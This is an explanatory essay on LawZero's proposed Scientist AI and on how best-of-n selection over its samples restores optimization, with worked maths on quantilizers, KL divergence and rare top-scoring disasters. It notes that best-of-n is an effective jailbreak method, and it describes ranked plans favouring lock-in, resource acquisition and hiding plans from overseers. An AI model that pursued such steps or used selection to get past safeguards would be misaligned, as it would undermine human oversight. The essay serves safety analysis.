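# How selecting the best of many samples turns a non-agentic Scientist AI back into an optimizer

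## The Scientist AI and sampling in proportion to probability

The Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. Computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on it at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that grew out of his worries about AI's risks. Most leading AI companies are building agents, which are systems that plan and act to reach goals. Bengio and his colleagues expect very capable agents to pick up goals that nobody gave them, such as avoiding shutdown. They want a system that answers factual questions and has no stake in what people do with the answers. It would help scientists, check the actions that AI agents propose, and help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent.

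Part of the design's safety comes from how the system chooses among candidates. When it needs a theory or an experiment, it draws one at random, with better candidates more likely to be drawn, instead of searching for the best one. A user can undo this restraint by drawing many candidates and keeping the one that scores highest on a measure the user chose. How much of the restraint remains depends on how the sampling works and what the designers wanted it to do.

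### Theories and their probabilities

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them. Each theory is a causal model, written as a set of statements in ordinary or formal language about what causes what. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same query always returns the same probability.

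The world model must learn from real data, while the inference machine can in principle learn from synthetic examples that the world model generates. The paper compares this to the board game Go. The rules fit on a page, but playing well takes a large neural network. DeepMind's AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules.

The world model weighs each theory by its posterior, which combines a prior and a likelihood. A theory's prior is its weight before considering the data. In the Scientist AI, the prior halves with every extra bit needed to write the theory down, so short theories start with much more weight than long ones. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data if the theory is true. The posterior is the prior multiplied by the likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all theories add up to one.

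In a hypothetical drug trial, several patients show raised liver enzymes. Theory A holds that the drug acts on its intended target and does nothing else. Theory B adds that the liver breaks the drug down into a toxic by-product. That addition takes three more bits to state, so B starts with one-eighth of A's prior weight. If enzyme readings like these have a probability of 0.1 under A and 0.4 under B, multiplying each theory's prior weight by its probability gives 8 × 0.1 for A and 1 × 0.4 for B. The ratio is two to one, so the posterior is two-thirds for A and one-third for B. A sampler that follows the posterior will propose A in about two draws out of three and B in the rest.

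Now someone asks whether a year on the drug will damage a patient's liver. If the chance is 1% under A and 40% under B, the average weighted by the posterior is 14%. A system that had kept only the more probable theory would have answered 1%. A rule that blocks any treatment with more than a 5% risk would stop the drug at the averaged estimate but allow it at 1%. Bengio and colleagues used this kind of case in 2025 to defend the Bayesian approach. They point out that ordinary training methods do equally well by their own standard if they put all the probability on one of several good explanations, and that explanation may be the one that misses the danger.

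Nobody can list every theory and average over the whole list, so neural networks have to approximate both the posterior and the average. The Scientist AI proposal uses training objectives whose only best solution is the correct probabilities, and the approximation is expected to improve as computing power grows.

### Changes of name and of division in 2026

LawZero has since renamed the parts twice and slightly changed how they divide the work. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from March, calls the part that returns probabilities the estimator and the part that proposes hypotheses the generator. The estimator must be neutral, but the generator may produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because the estimator judges them before they have any effect. The idea comes from the theory of proof systems, where a limited but reliable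 verifier can make good use of a powerful, untrusted prover.

The overview also explains how the system could learn from human text without absorbing the purposes of the people who wrote it. LawZero would first rewrite the training data to attribute each claim to its source, a step the overview calls contextualization. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would be replaced with the true statement that Ptolemy wrote it. The model would then have to infer whether the Sun does revolve around the Earth.

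*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) sets out a formal version of the Scientist AI. Its Predictor approximates the posterior over an enormous collection of true-or-false statements. An Explainer helps by proposing a few unobserved statements that bear on the query. If the query is whether a mathematical conjecture holds, the Explainer might propose the steps of a proof sketch. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each step, and the system can average over several sketches.

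The Scaffold is the code around these parts that calls the Predictor and other tools and selects what to release. The Predictor also serves as the Guardrail by estimating how much releasing an answer would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the system withholds the answer.

| Role | 2025 | March 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
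| Proposes theories or explanations | World model | Generator | Explainer |
| Returns probabilities | Inference machine | Estimator | Predictor |
| Calls the other parts and releases outputs | No separate name | No separate name | Scaffold |
| Blocks risky outputs | Guardrail | Guardrail | Guardrail |

The rows do not match perfectly. The 2025 world model samples from the posterior, so it seldom produces a poor theory. The July definition of the Explainer requires only that its proposals be relevant to the query, and the Predictor weighs them by probability afterwards. A user who could see the Explainer's proposals without the probabilities the Predictor assigns them might therefore be using something less restrained than the 2025 sampler.

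### Matching a reward and maximizing it

The 2025 proposal's preferred method for learning to sample is the generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced in 2021. A GFlowNet builds an object, such as a molecule or a causal theory, piece by piece, making a random choice at each step. Its designers supply a reward function that gives every finished object a positive number. Training then adjusts the network until the chance of producing an object is proportional to its reward, so an object with reward 6 turns up twice as often as one with reward 3. The method suits posteriors because the rewards need not add up to one. The GFlowNet only needs the prior times likelihood of individual theories, which is far easier to compute than the sum over all theories. With a training loss of exactly zero, the network would sample exactly from the target distribution.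 Real networks fall short of that, and they can miss a whole family of good theories if they never come across a member of it in training.

Bengio and colleagues contrast this reward matching with reward maximization, the usual aim of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to collect as much reward as it can. A maximizer can settle on any one strategy that does well, while a reward-matching system tries to cover all such strategies.

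If one of 1,001 candidate plans has a reward of 10 and the other thousand have a reward of 9, a maximizer returns the first plan every time, whereas a proportional sampler returns it about once in 900 draws. The sampler gives up very little if the extra point of reward is real, but if the point is an error, the maximizer still picks that plan every time. The authors use "false treasures" for prizes that exist only in a faulty model of the world, and they warn that optimizing against an overconfident model will find them.

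Proportional sampling is mild in this sense, but only relative to the rewards. If the plan with reward 10 had a reward of nine million instead, the sampler would return it in 99.9% of draws. Designers can produce the same effect deliberately by raising all rewards to some power before sampling, which specialists call lowering the temperature. At the 50th power, the plan with reward 10 comes out in 16% of draws, and at the 100th power, in 97%. The 2025 proposal treats this as a useful option, since a GFlowNet at low temperature becomes an approximate optimizer for hard combinatorial problems, which could help in the search for good explanations.

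The same paper warns that if users ask the system for plans of action, sampling the high-probability ones "might mimic reward maximization" and bring back some of its dangers, even though the system was never rewarded for acting. The worry is smaller for theories, because when the posterior concentrates on one theory, that is normally because the data support it. A plan, however, can get a high probability because it is likely to reach a goal, whatever else it does on the way.

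### The quantilizer and its cost bound

Jessica Taylor's paper *Quantilizers* (2016) gave mild optimization a precise form. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation, and a utility function that ranks them. A maximizer takes the top-ranked action. A quantilizer with parameter q takes the top-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.01, it samples from the best 1% of the base distribution.

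Taylor's guarantee concerns harms that the utility function leaves out. Write γ(a) for the base probability of action a. The quantilizer chooses an action inside the top fraction with probability γ(a)/q and never chooses one outside it. (If an action straddles the boundary, only part of its probability counts.) No action therefore becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. Multiply each action's probability by its cost, add up, and for any cost that is never negative:

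expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under the base distribution

The bound is attractive because it holds without anyone writing down the cost function. If one base action in a million is a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a disaster with probability at most one in ten thousand per choice. But any flaw in the base distribution carries over to the bound. The bound also loosens as q shrinks, and as q approaches zero, the quantilizer becomes a maximizer and the bound no longer rules anything out.

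Proportional sampling has a similar bound. Compared with a uniform draw, it multiplies any candidate's probability by at most the highest reward divided by the average reward. For the 1,001 plans above, that is 10 divided by slightly more than 9, or about 1.11, so the expected hidden harm can grow by at most 11%. Raising the rewards to the 100th power increases the factor to about 975.

Asking for a plan on the condition that it succeeds has a comparable effect. If one plan in a hundred would succeed, the condition can make a given plan up to a hundred times as likely, the same factor as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01. Even an innocent-looking query can therefore apply a fair amount of optimization, depending on how ambitious its condition is. All these factors describe a single draw that the user accepts whatever it is. A user who takes n draws and keeps the best samples from a different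 distribution, tilted toward the plans they rank highest.

### The three pillars of agency

LawZero's argument that its system is not an agent goes beyond the sampling rule. Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. A bathroom scale can only show a weight, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another, other things being equal. A chess program has it because it favors winning over losing. A classifier that simply fits its data lacks it, but gains a preference if its designers count errors on one class double. Intelligence covers knowledge, learning and reasoning.

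According to the Scientist AI proposal, dangerous agency needs all three pillars, so removing any one would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. LawZero wants to keep the intelligence and restrict the affordances and goals. It limits the system to computing and reporting probabilities, and tries to keep goals out by never rewarding or selecting a model during training for the effects of its answers on the world. The designers weaken two pillars, although removing one would be enough in theory, because both are matters of degree and they want a safety margin.

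The two restricted pillars are also the two that an outsider can most easily supply. A few lines of code can carry out whatever a model proposes, and a ranking of its proposals expresses a preference among outcomes. The 2025 proposal comes close to making this point about ordinary language models. It says that a model that has only learned to predict human text has no goals in the proposal's sense, but that people can use it in a goal-directed way by putting suitable code around it and writing a goal into its input. There is no obvious reason why a more accurate predictor would be harder to use this way.

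### What LawZero has built so far

LawZero has so far published a design for the Scientist AI and arguments for it, but no finished system. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that much remained to be done. The July paper lists requirements for contextualization but does not give a completed algorithm. Its main theorem bounds the chance that training yields a dangerous Predictor, but the bound depends on assumptions that nobody has yet tested on a real system. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, LawZero calls the result a formal case that rests on assumptions and mentions proposed experiments to check them.

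The sampling methods have a longer but narrow record. According to the 2025 proposal, researchers had used GFlowNets to sample causal models from a posterior only in particular domains and with networks far smaller than today's leading models. LawZero is still working towards the Scientist AI, according to its *Research* page. The page lists one experimental study, on whether language models can detect disturbances to their internal activations, but it used existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families.

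The first product may look rather different from the full design. Patriquin (2026) reported in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* that LawZero had about 40 staff and that its immediate goal was a guardrail to attach to existing commercial models. That fits the 2025 short-term plan to fine-tune an existing model, but the July paper requires that the true Predictor not start from a pre-trained language model. For now, any evidence about how such a sampler behaves when people select among its outputs has to come from other systems.

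### How a user could turn it into an agent

"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (2025) acknowledges that someone could turn the Scientist AI into an agent, "intentionally or inadvertently". Without changing the system's internals, a user could write a program that repeatedly asks it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carries out the answers. If the program also reports the results back to the system, the two together start to keep track of their own situation. The paper proposes running a second copy of the Scientist AI as a guardrail against such uses, but adds that no technical measure will be enough without laws and international treaties.

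One remark in the March overview is hard to reconcile with this. Fornasiere and colleagues write that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the Scientist AI averages over them and has no drive to run an experiment to decide between them. They add that it offers "no channel through which a user could instill" such a drive. That may be true of the estimator alone, but it looks wrong for an estimator combined with a program that ranks possible experiments by how much they would reveal and runs the top one. Bengio and colleagues are more careful in the July paper. They accept that the whole system may be agentic even when the Predictor is not, and their theorem does not cover human misuse or the safety of agentic scaffolds.

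Selection takes less work than the program that the paper describes, because the user doesn't have to ask what an agent would do or feed anything back. She requests a thousand plans for her business, ranks them by expected profit and carries out the top one. The sampler drew the plans without favoring profit over loss, but she carries out the one that looks most profitable. If her method of estimating profit is flawed, each of the thousand plans is another chance for the flaw to determine which plan ranks first.

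## What keeping the best of n samples does to the distribution

The business owner who ranks a thousand plans and carries out the top one is using best-of-n, with n = 1,000. Engineers often use it to improve a language model's answers without retraining. They draw several answers to a question, score them with a second model and return the highest-scoring one. Researchers have worked out exactly how this changes the output. Their results require only that the draws are independent and come from one base distribution, so they also apply to a Scientist AI.

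Suppose a sampler draws plans in proportion to reward, and there are three plans, with rewards of 1, 2 and 7. A single draw gives the top plan 70% of the time. Drawing three times and keeping the plan with the highest reward gives the top plan 97.3% of the time, because the chance that all three draws miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The worst plan's chance falls from 10% to 0.1%, because it is kept only if all three draws land on it.

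### The distribution of the winner

When there are very many possible outputs, it is easier to treat the score as continuous, so that two outputs never tie. Take one output, and let F be the share of the base distribution that scores lower. For this output to win, one of the n draws must produce it and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the one that produces it, and the rest score lower with probability F^(n−1). Therefore:

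density after selection = n × F^(n−1) × base density

*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) starts from this formula. The factor n × F^(n−1) is the density ratio. It is largest, at n, for the highest-scoring output, where F = 1, so best-of-n never makes any output more than n times as likely as it was.

Keeping the best of ten samples makes an output at the 99th percentile of the score about nine times as likely, and one at the median about a fiftieth as likely. Outputs above the 77th percentile become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With a thousand samples, only the top 0.7% become more likely.

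Drawing more samples can make a high-scoring output less likely to be selected. Compared with a single sample, the output at the 99th percentile is nine times as likely when n = 10 and 37 times as likely when n = 100. At n = 1,000 it is 23 times less likely, because a thousand draws nearly always include something better. A harmful plan that scores well but below the very top is therefore most likely to be selected at moderate n, while one with the top score becomes more likely with every extra draw.

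### Win rate and KL divergence

The win rate is the chance that the selected output scores higher than a single fresh draw from the base distribution. If we draw n + 1 samples and pick one at random as the rival, the rival has the highest score with probability 1/(n + 1), so the best of the other n wins with probability n/(n + 1). That is 91% when n is 10 and 99.9% when n is 1,000. The win rate is also the winner's average percentile, so it can rise only slightly once n passes a few dozen.

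KL divergence measures the change in the whole distribution. It is the average, over outputs after selection, of the natural logarithm of the density ratio. For best-of-n that logarithm is ln n + (n − 1) ln F. The winner's F has density n × F^(n−1) between 0 and 1, and under that density the average of ln F is −1/n. Putting this in gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The KL divergence is zero at n = 1, since keeping the best of one sample changes nothing. At n = 10 it is 1.40 nats. It grows slowly for large n, where each doubling of the number of samples adds about 0.69 nats.

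The average score also grows slowly with the number of draws. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved that if the score's tails are no fatter than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise the average score by at most σ × √(2 × KL). This bound is 1.67σ for ten draws and 3.44σ for a thousand. When the score is exactly normal, the actual gains are about 1.54σ and 3.24σ. Going from ten draws to a thousand roughly doubles the gain in score, but it multiplies by a hundred the maximum factor by which selection can make any single output more likely. That is a poor trade for anyone worried about rare harms, though it looks better when the score has fat tails, since a few outputs may then be worth far more than the rest.

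### When the number of outputs is small

Real systems produce one of a finite number of possible texts, so the chance that best-of-n returns a particular output is pⁿ − qⁿ, where p is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than that output and q is the probability that it scores lower. In the example with three plans, best-of-3 returns the middle plan with probability 0.3³ − 0.1³, or 2.6%.

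For several years, papers on language models treated the KL formula above as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, showed that for discrete outputs it is only an upper bound. Their simplest example is a fair coin where heads scores higher than tails. Selecting the best of any number of flips can at most raise the chance of heads from 50% to 100%, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.40 nats for ten flips and keeps growing with more. For the three plans, the true divergence after best-of-3 is 0.26 nats, while the formula gives 0.43. Mroueh later extended the bound beyond finite sets of outputs and gave conditions under which it is exact, including that the score is continuous and no two outputs have the same score.

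The formula's error is small when the sampler rarely produces the same output twice. Beirami and colleagues proved that if no output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. A long business plan can be worded in so many ways that δ is tiny, so the formula should be nearly right for a thousand draws. But when the researchers asked Google's Gemma 9B model a question with a short factual answer, the capital of France, the formula was already well above the true value at about twenty draws.

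One of their constructed examples is more worrying. It has five possible outputs; the highest-scoring one has a probability of one in ten thousand, and the other four share the rest equally. For the first hundred draws or so, selection mostly finds the second-best output, and by n = 100 the true divergence has levelled off at about 1.4 nats. Past ten thousand draws it climbs towards 9.2, as the rare output starts to appear among the samples and get selected. A tester who stopped at a hundred draws would see a distribution that seemed to have settled, and might conclude that further sampling was harmless.

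### How close best-of-n comes to the optimum

A developer who wants high-scoring outputs could retrain the model instead of sampling from it repeatedly. Gui and colleagues found the distribution with the highest win rate at a given KL divergence from the base. It is the base density multiplied by e^(cF) and rescaled, where a larger constant c means stronger selection. Best-of-n multiplies by F^(n−1) instead, and its win rate is almost as high. The gap is largest at n = 2, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of the time and the optimum at the same divergence wins about 67.6%, and it shrinks as n grows.

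So a user without access to the model's weights can draw samples, rank them, and get about as much win rate per nat as the best possible retraining would give. But she has to draw n samples for every answer, which is why Gui and colleagues went on to train a model to imitate best-of-n in a single draw.

The result depends on KL divergence being the right measure of how far the outputs have moved, and the paper's own experiments give some reason to doubt that it is. Other training methods with similar win rates nearly doubled the average response length, which the estimated divergence did not capture well. A more serious problem for safety is that KL is an average, so a rare disaster contributes very little to it even after selection has made that disaster a thousand times more likely.

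### Best-of-n and the quantilizer

A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same largest density ratio as best-of-n, so the same cost bound applies to both. If costs are never negative, the expected cost under either method is at most n times that of the base distribution. The bound is easier to prove for best-of-n. The winner is one of the n draws, so its cost can't exceed the sum of their costs, which on average is n times the expected cost of one draw. This argument doesn't depend on the score, so the bound holds even if the score is badly wrong or someone malicious chooses among the draws.

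Best-of-10 differs in other respects from a quantilizer with q = 0.1. It returns an output from below the top tenth of the base distribution 35% of the time, which the quantilizer never does, but within the top tenth it favors the highest-scoring outputs more than the quantilizer does. Beirami and colleagues analyzed a procedure called rewind-and-repeat, which keeps drawing until an output reaches a set score. If a share q of the base distribution reaches that score, the result has the same distribution as a quantilizer's output. A user who keeps asking for plans until one has a projected profit of 20% is therefore running a quantilizer. The procedure takes 1/q draws on average and has a win rate of 1 − q/2 and a KL divergence of ln(1/q).

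At an average of ten draws each, this quantilizer has a higher win rate than best-of-10 (95% against 91%) but also a higher divergence (2.30 nats against 1.40). Which is milder depends on what one holds fixed. A quantilizer with the same 1.40 nats of divergence as best-of-10 has q of about 0.25 and wins only 88% of the time, so best-of-10 looks better. But that quantilizer makes no output more than about four times as likely, while best-of-10 can make an output up to ten times as likely. Carey's forum post *When to Use Quantilization* explains that the largest ratio should matter more when the cost is unknown, because all of the hidden cost could come from the action whose probability the selector has raised the most. Quantilizing gets the highest score for a given limit on that ratio.

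In practice, people treat best-of-N sampling and quantilizing as near substitutes. In the comments on another forum post, *Explained Simply: Quantilizers*, one reader suggests building a quantilizer from a language model by estimating a percentile and rejecting samples below it, then adds that taking the best of N samples is simpler and "almost as good". That is reasonable for small N, but the same code that optimizes mildly at N = 10 is close to a maximizer at N = 1,000,000.

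The bound covers only a single choice. When someone selects again at each step of a plan, the factors can multiply. *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of Taylor's work, warned that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. The bound also fails if hidden effects can be good as well as bad. Suppose half the plans do some unmeasured good and the other half do equal unmeasured harm. The average hidden harm is zero, so n times that average is also zero, but selecting with a score that happens to favor the harmful half will still lead to harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, proved more generally that if the hidden part of the reward has no limit in either direction and is known only to be acceptable on average, then only copying the base distribution has any guarantee.

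Mroueh's bound on another measure, the chi-squared divergence, is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n. By a standard inequality, the average of any hidden effect, good or bad, can then shift by at most the square root of this bound times the effect's standard deviation in the base distribution. The limit is about 2 standard deviations for ten draws and 22 for a thousand, though the second is probably too loose to reassure anyone.

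### Selecting from outputs that someone has already selected

If one person takes the best of n draws, and another collects m such winners and keeps the best by the same score, the result is exactly a best-of-mn, because the highest of the m winning scores is also the highest of all mn scores. The chance that one winner scores below a given output is F^n, so the chance that all m winners do is (F^n)^m, or F^(mn). Comparing the winners of a hundred sessions of ten draws each therefore has the same effect as one session of a thousand draws.

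Selection also weakens a quantilizer's safety guarantee. Taking the best of m draws multiplies its largest density ratio by up to m, so the cost bound loosens from 1/q to m/q. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 kept the risk of disaster to one in ten thousand per choice. Taking the best of a hundred of its outputs can raise that risk to about 1%. The guarantee therefore depends on the user's choice of m as well as the designers' choice of q.

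When the two rankings use different scores, the exact rule for combining them no longer applies, but the total number of draws still limits the density ratio. For example, someone might keep the cheapest of ten plans, repeat this a hundred times, and then pick the most profitable of the hundred winners. This takes a thousand draws, so no plan can become more than a thousand times as likely as it was under the original distribution.

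### Rank replaces reward

Best-of-n picks the sample with the highest reward, whether it leads slightly or by a factor of a thousand. It therefore loses the mildness of proportional sampling, in which a slightly higher reward makes a sample only slightly more likely to be chosen.

Suppose one extreme plan has a reward of 1,000 and a million other plans have a reward of 1 each. The proportional sampler draws the extreme plan with probability 1,000/1,001,000, or about 0.1%. That is about a thousand times the probability under a uniform draw, but 99.9% of draws still produce an ordinary plan. If a user draws a thousand plans and keeps the one with the highest reward, the chance that every draw misses the extreme plan is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%, so she ends up with the extreme plan about 63% of the time.

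Lowering the temperature, which means raising the rewards to a higher power, can have the same effect. Raising them to a power of about 2.1 would produce the extreme plan in 63% of single draws. In the example with rewards of 1, 2 and 7, best-of-3 is almost the same as cubing the rewards, which would produce the top plan 97.4% of the time.

The comparison is very different when the rewards are close together. The previous section had 1,001 plans, one with a reward of 10 and the rest with a reward of 9, and a proportional sampler returned the first plan about once in 900 draws. Best-of-1,000 returns it 67% of the time. Matching this through the temperature setting would mean sampling in proportion to roughly the 72nd power of the rewards, which a designer would be unlikely to do by accident. Best-of-1,000 makes the plan 671 times as likely as under a uniform draw, whereas a single proportional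 draw makes it only 11% more likely. The sampler's caution would be most useful if the extra point of reward were a scoring mistake, and selection removes nearly all of that caution. Softened forms of best-of-n, which choose among the samples at random but make higher-scoring ones more likely, keep some of it.

### A rare disaster with the top score

The worst case for any of these methods is a disastrous plan that is rare but scores higher than every other plan. In the table below, such a plan has a probability of one in a million in the base distribution. Best-of-n selects it whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n. The last column gives the probability that a quantilizer with q = 1/n selects it.

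| Draws (n) | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) | Disaster chosen by best-of-n | Disaster chosen by quantilizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 1.40 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 5.91 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 12.82 | 63% | 100% |

The win rates and divergences come from formulas that assume a continuous score. The disastrous plan is a single output with nonzero probability, so the true divergence in the last row is slightly lower, at about 12.79.

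Between the second and third rows, KL divergence slightly more than doubles while the chance of disaster rises more than 600-fold. Limiting users to 6 nats would keep the risk near one in a thousand in this example, but only because the disaster has a base probability of one in a million. If the base probability were one in a thousand, best-of-1,000 would select the disaster 63% of the time at much the same divergence. The risk is roughly n times the base probability until n approaches the reciprocal of that probability, after which the disaster is more likely than not to be selected. Setting a safe n therefore requires knowing how often the sampler produces top-scoring disasters, and a test with fewer draws than the reciprocal would probably not produce even one.

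People already use this property against language models. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial score is an effective jailbreak, a way to get a model past its safety training. Even if the model refuses a harmful request almost every time, the attacker needs only one sample in which it complies.

The quantilizer does no better here, and in the last row of the table it does worse. When q is one in a million, its top fraction contains only the disastrous plan, so it always chooses that plan, while best-of-n still has a 37% chance of never drawing it.

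### What selection cannot reach

Best-of-n can never select a plan with a base probability of zero, however high its score. A true maximizer, by contrast, could search through every possible plan, including ones that no sampler trained on human evidence would propose. Carey shows that if a method gives any probability to an action outside the base distribution, nothing limits the hidden harm that action might do, because the base distribution provides no evidence about it.

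The limit also applies to good plans. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure of coverage, or whether the base distribution puts enough probability on high-scoring outputs for selection to find them. In the extreme case where only the best output is acceptable, this measure equals one divided by that output's base probability, which is also the average number of draws needed to produce it.

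Neural networks seldom give any output a probability of exactly zero, so in practice the limit is how many samples a user can draw. If a plan has a base probability of one in a trillion, a user who draws a million samples has a one-in-a-million chance of seeing it. But she can change the base distribution by changing the question. If she adds a condition that one plan in a million meets, the probability of a plan that meets it can rise from one in a trillion to one in a million. If that plan has the top score, she will then select it from a million samples 63% of the time.

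## Selecting among theories, plans and experiments

The same best-of-n formulas apply to theories, business plans and mathematical proofs, but the harm selection can do varies greatly among them because it depends on what the sampler produces and what the selector ranks by.

### Theories ranked by probability

Suppose engineers at a chemical plant want to run a reactor hotter than before and ask a Scientist AI for theories of how the reaction will behave. Under the stable theory, which has a posterior probability of 60%, nothing goes wrong. Under the runaway theory, which has a probability of 40%, the reaction speeds up until the vessel bursts. Averaging over both theories gives a 40% risk of an explosion, but if the engineers use only the more probable theory, they get a risk of zero.

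A single random draw is not much better, since it yields the stable theory 60% of the time. To get a cautious prediction, the engineers have to use all the draws. If they draw 100 theories and average the predictions, their estimate will typically be within about five percentage points of the correct 40%, and more draws will bring it closer. If they keep only the most probable theory they have drawn, more draws make the answer worse, and with four draws they end up with the stable theory 97% of the time. In the July 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues average over the Explainer's samples when answering a query, which is the safe way to use them.

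If the most probable theory has probability p, the average prediction is p times that theory's prediction plus (1 − p) times the average prediction of the rest, so using that theory alone changes the answer by at most 1 − p. The reactor example reaches this limit, with a gap of 40 percentage points. Once the evidence has pushed one theory to 99.9%, ignoring the others can understate the risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. That is fine for many decisions, but not for a reactor beside a town, where people might tolerate a risk of only one in a million.

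The leading theory can also have a small share of the total. Say the stable theory has a probability of 30%, and 70 other theories have 1% each, every one describing a different way for the vessel to fail. The averaged risk is 70%, and the selected theory still gives zero. This pattern may be common, because the Scientist AI's prior halves with every extra bit. A theory that fits the data equally well but takes five more bits to describe a particular failure starts at about a thirtieth of the simple theory's weight. Each failure theory then loses to the simple one, even though together they are more probable. Ranking by probability therefore leans toward reassuring theories wherever a danger takes extra words to describe. (Sometimes it is the safety of a system that takes the extra words, and then the lean goes the other way.)

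The same loss could occur inside a guardrail. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues want the guardrail to consider many interpretations of a safety rule and reject actions that are dangerous under any sufficiently plausible one. For example, a rule against releasing gas "near homes" might mean within the legal distance, or anywhere the neighbors could breathe it. A developer who kept only the most likely interpretation to save computing time would leave a loophole whenever the other one was right. Keeping the most alarming interpretation or theory would instead make the guardrail too cautious. A theory with a posterior probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 draws, so a guardrail that blocked anything dangerous under any drawn theory would be less useful, though no less safe, because it would stop many harmless actions.

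### Theories ranked by how welcome they are

The engineers now run a small bench test, which signals danger 80% of the time if the runaway theory is true and 20% of the time if the stable theory is true. Two danger signals in a row lower the stable theory's probability from 60% to 8.6%. Ranking the theories by probability would now put the runaway theory first. But the plant's manager has promised higher output, so she draws 50 theories and keeps the one that suits her best, which is the stable theory 99% of the time.

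Evidence barely constrains someone who selects this way. It changes only how many samples she needs, which is about 12 on average after two danger signals and about 170 after four. If she keeps drawing, she will eventually find a respectable theory that supports what she already wanted to do, unless the evidence rules that theory out completely.

Bengio and colleagues count the Predictor's outputs as honest when only the prior, the class of models and the data determine them, not any preference about their effects. Each of the 50 theories could come from a sampler that meets this standard. The theory she keeps does not meet it, because she chose it according to her preference. An engineer who reads only that theory gets a biased account of the reactor, even though the sampler that produced it was honest.

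The July paper identifies a similar pressure in today's chatbots. Companies train them partly on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater. The paper gives sycophancy, including the validation of dangerous beliefs and plans, as an example of what can go wrong with such systems. LawZero wants to keep this kind of reward out of training, but the manager brings it back afterwards by using her own approval as the score.

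Keeping the probability attached to the theory is a fairly easy protection. An engineer who sees "8.6%" beside the stable theory is unlikely to approve the hotter run. The manager can't improve that number by repeating the question, because the 2025 design returns the same probability for the same query, though rewording it might change the number slightly. The distortion depends mostly on her passing on the explanation without its probability, which is easy to do with a text.

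### Plans ranked by predicted success

A theory causes harm through what people believe, while a plan is a set of instructions. Whoever ranks the sampler's plans by predicted success and carries out the top one is planning by search, and the ranking gives that search its goal. A chess program does roughly the same when it generates moves, estimates where each one leads and plays the best.

Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximization. They were concerned about instrumental goals, which are useful as steps toward something else. They added that when the user's goal is hard to reach within the safety rules, the system may in effect search for loopholes in those rules.

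Instrumental goals can shape the winning plan even if the sampler has no goals. Suppose a company asks for plans to build a factory in twenty months, and each month there is a 3% chance that someone with the authority to cancel the project does. The chance that nobody cancels is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54%, so an ordinary plan can't have more than a 54% chance of success, however good its engineering. Suppose also that some plans include a contract with penalties so large that the board can no longer afford to stop. This lock-in removes the risk of cancellation and makes a plan 1.84 times as likely to succeed. The calculation would be the same for a mine, a merger or an election campaign.

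Suppose 2% of the sampler's plans contain the lock-in step. Asking for a plan on the condition that it succeeds raises the chance of drawing one of these to 3.6%, provided the plans are otherwise equally good. Drawing many plans and choosing the one most likely to succeed has a much larger effect. Suppose the rest of each plan would work with a probability between 60% and 90% if nobody cancelled it. Then every plan with the lock-in has at least a 60% chance of success, while ordinary plans have at most 49%, so a plan with the lock-in ranks first whenever the user draws one. This happens 18% of the time with ten draws and 87% of the time with a hundred. Some of these top-ranked plans will be poorly engineered and will rank above better ones only because nobody can cancel them.

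Acquiring resources works in much the same way. Spare money, staff and computing power cover failures that the planner did not foresee, so they raise the chance of success for nearly any goal. Hiding the plan from people who would object also raises that chance. The July paper summarizes the long-standing argument that a capable optimizer will tend to develop the subgoals of self-preservation and power-seeking, whatever its final goal, because they are useful for almost any objective. The argument usually places these subgoals inside the AI, but it works just as well when they come from the ranking, as in the factory example.

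Most steps of this kind are ordinary prudence. Companies keep cash reserves and sign contracts with penalties, so a sampler trained on evidence about how people behave will propose such steps too. But scoring plans by predicted success doesn't limit these steps to a reasonable amount, because a somewhat larger reserve or a slightly harsher penalty still raises the score a little. The people who might interrupt the plan also include its overseers.

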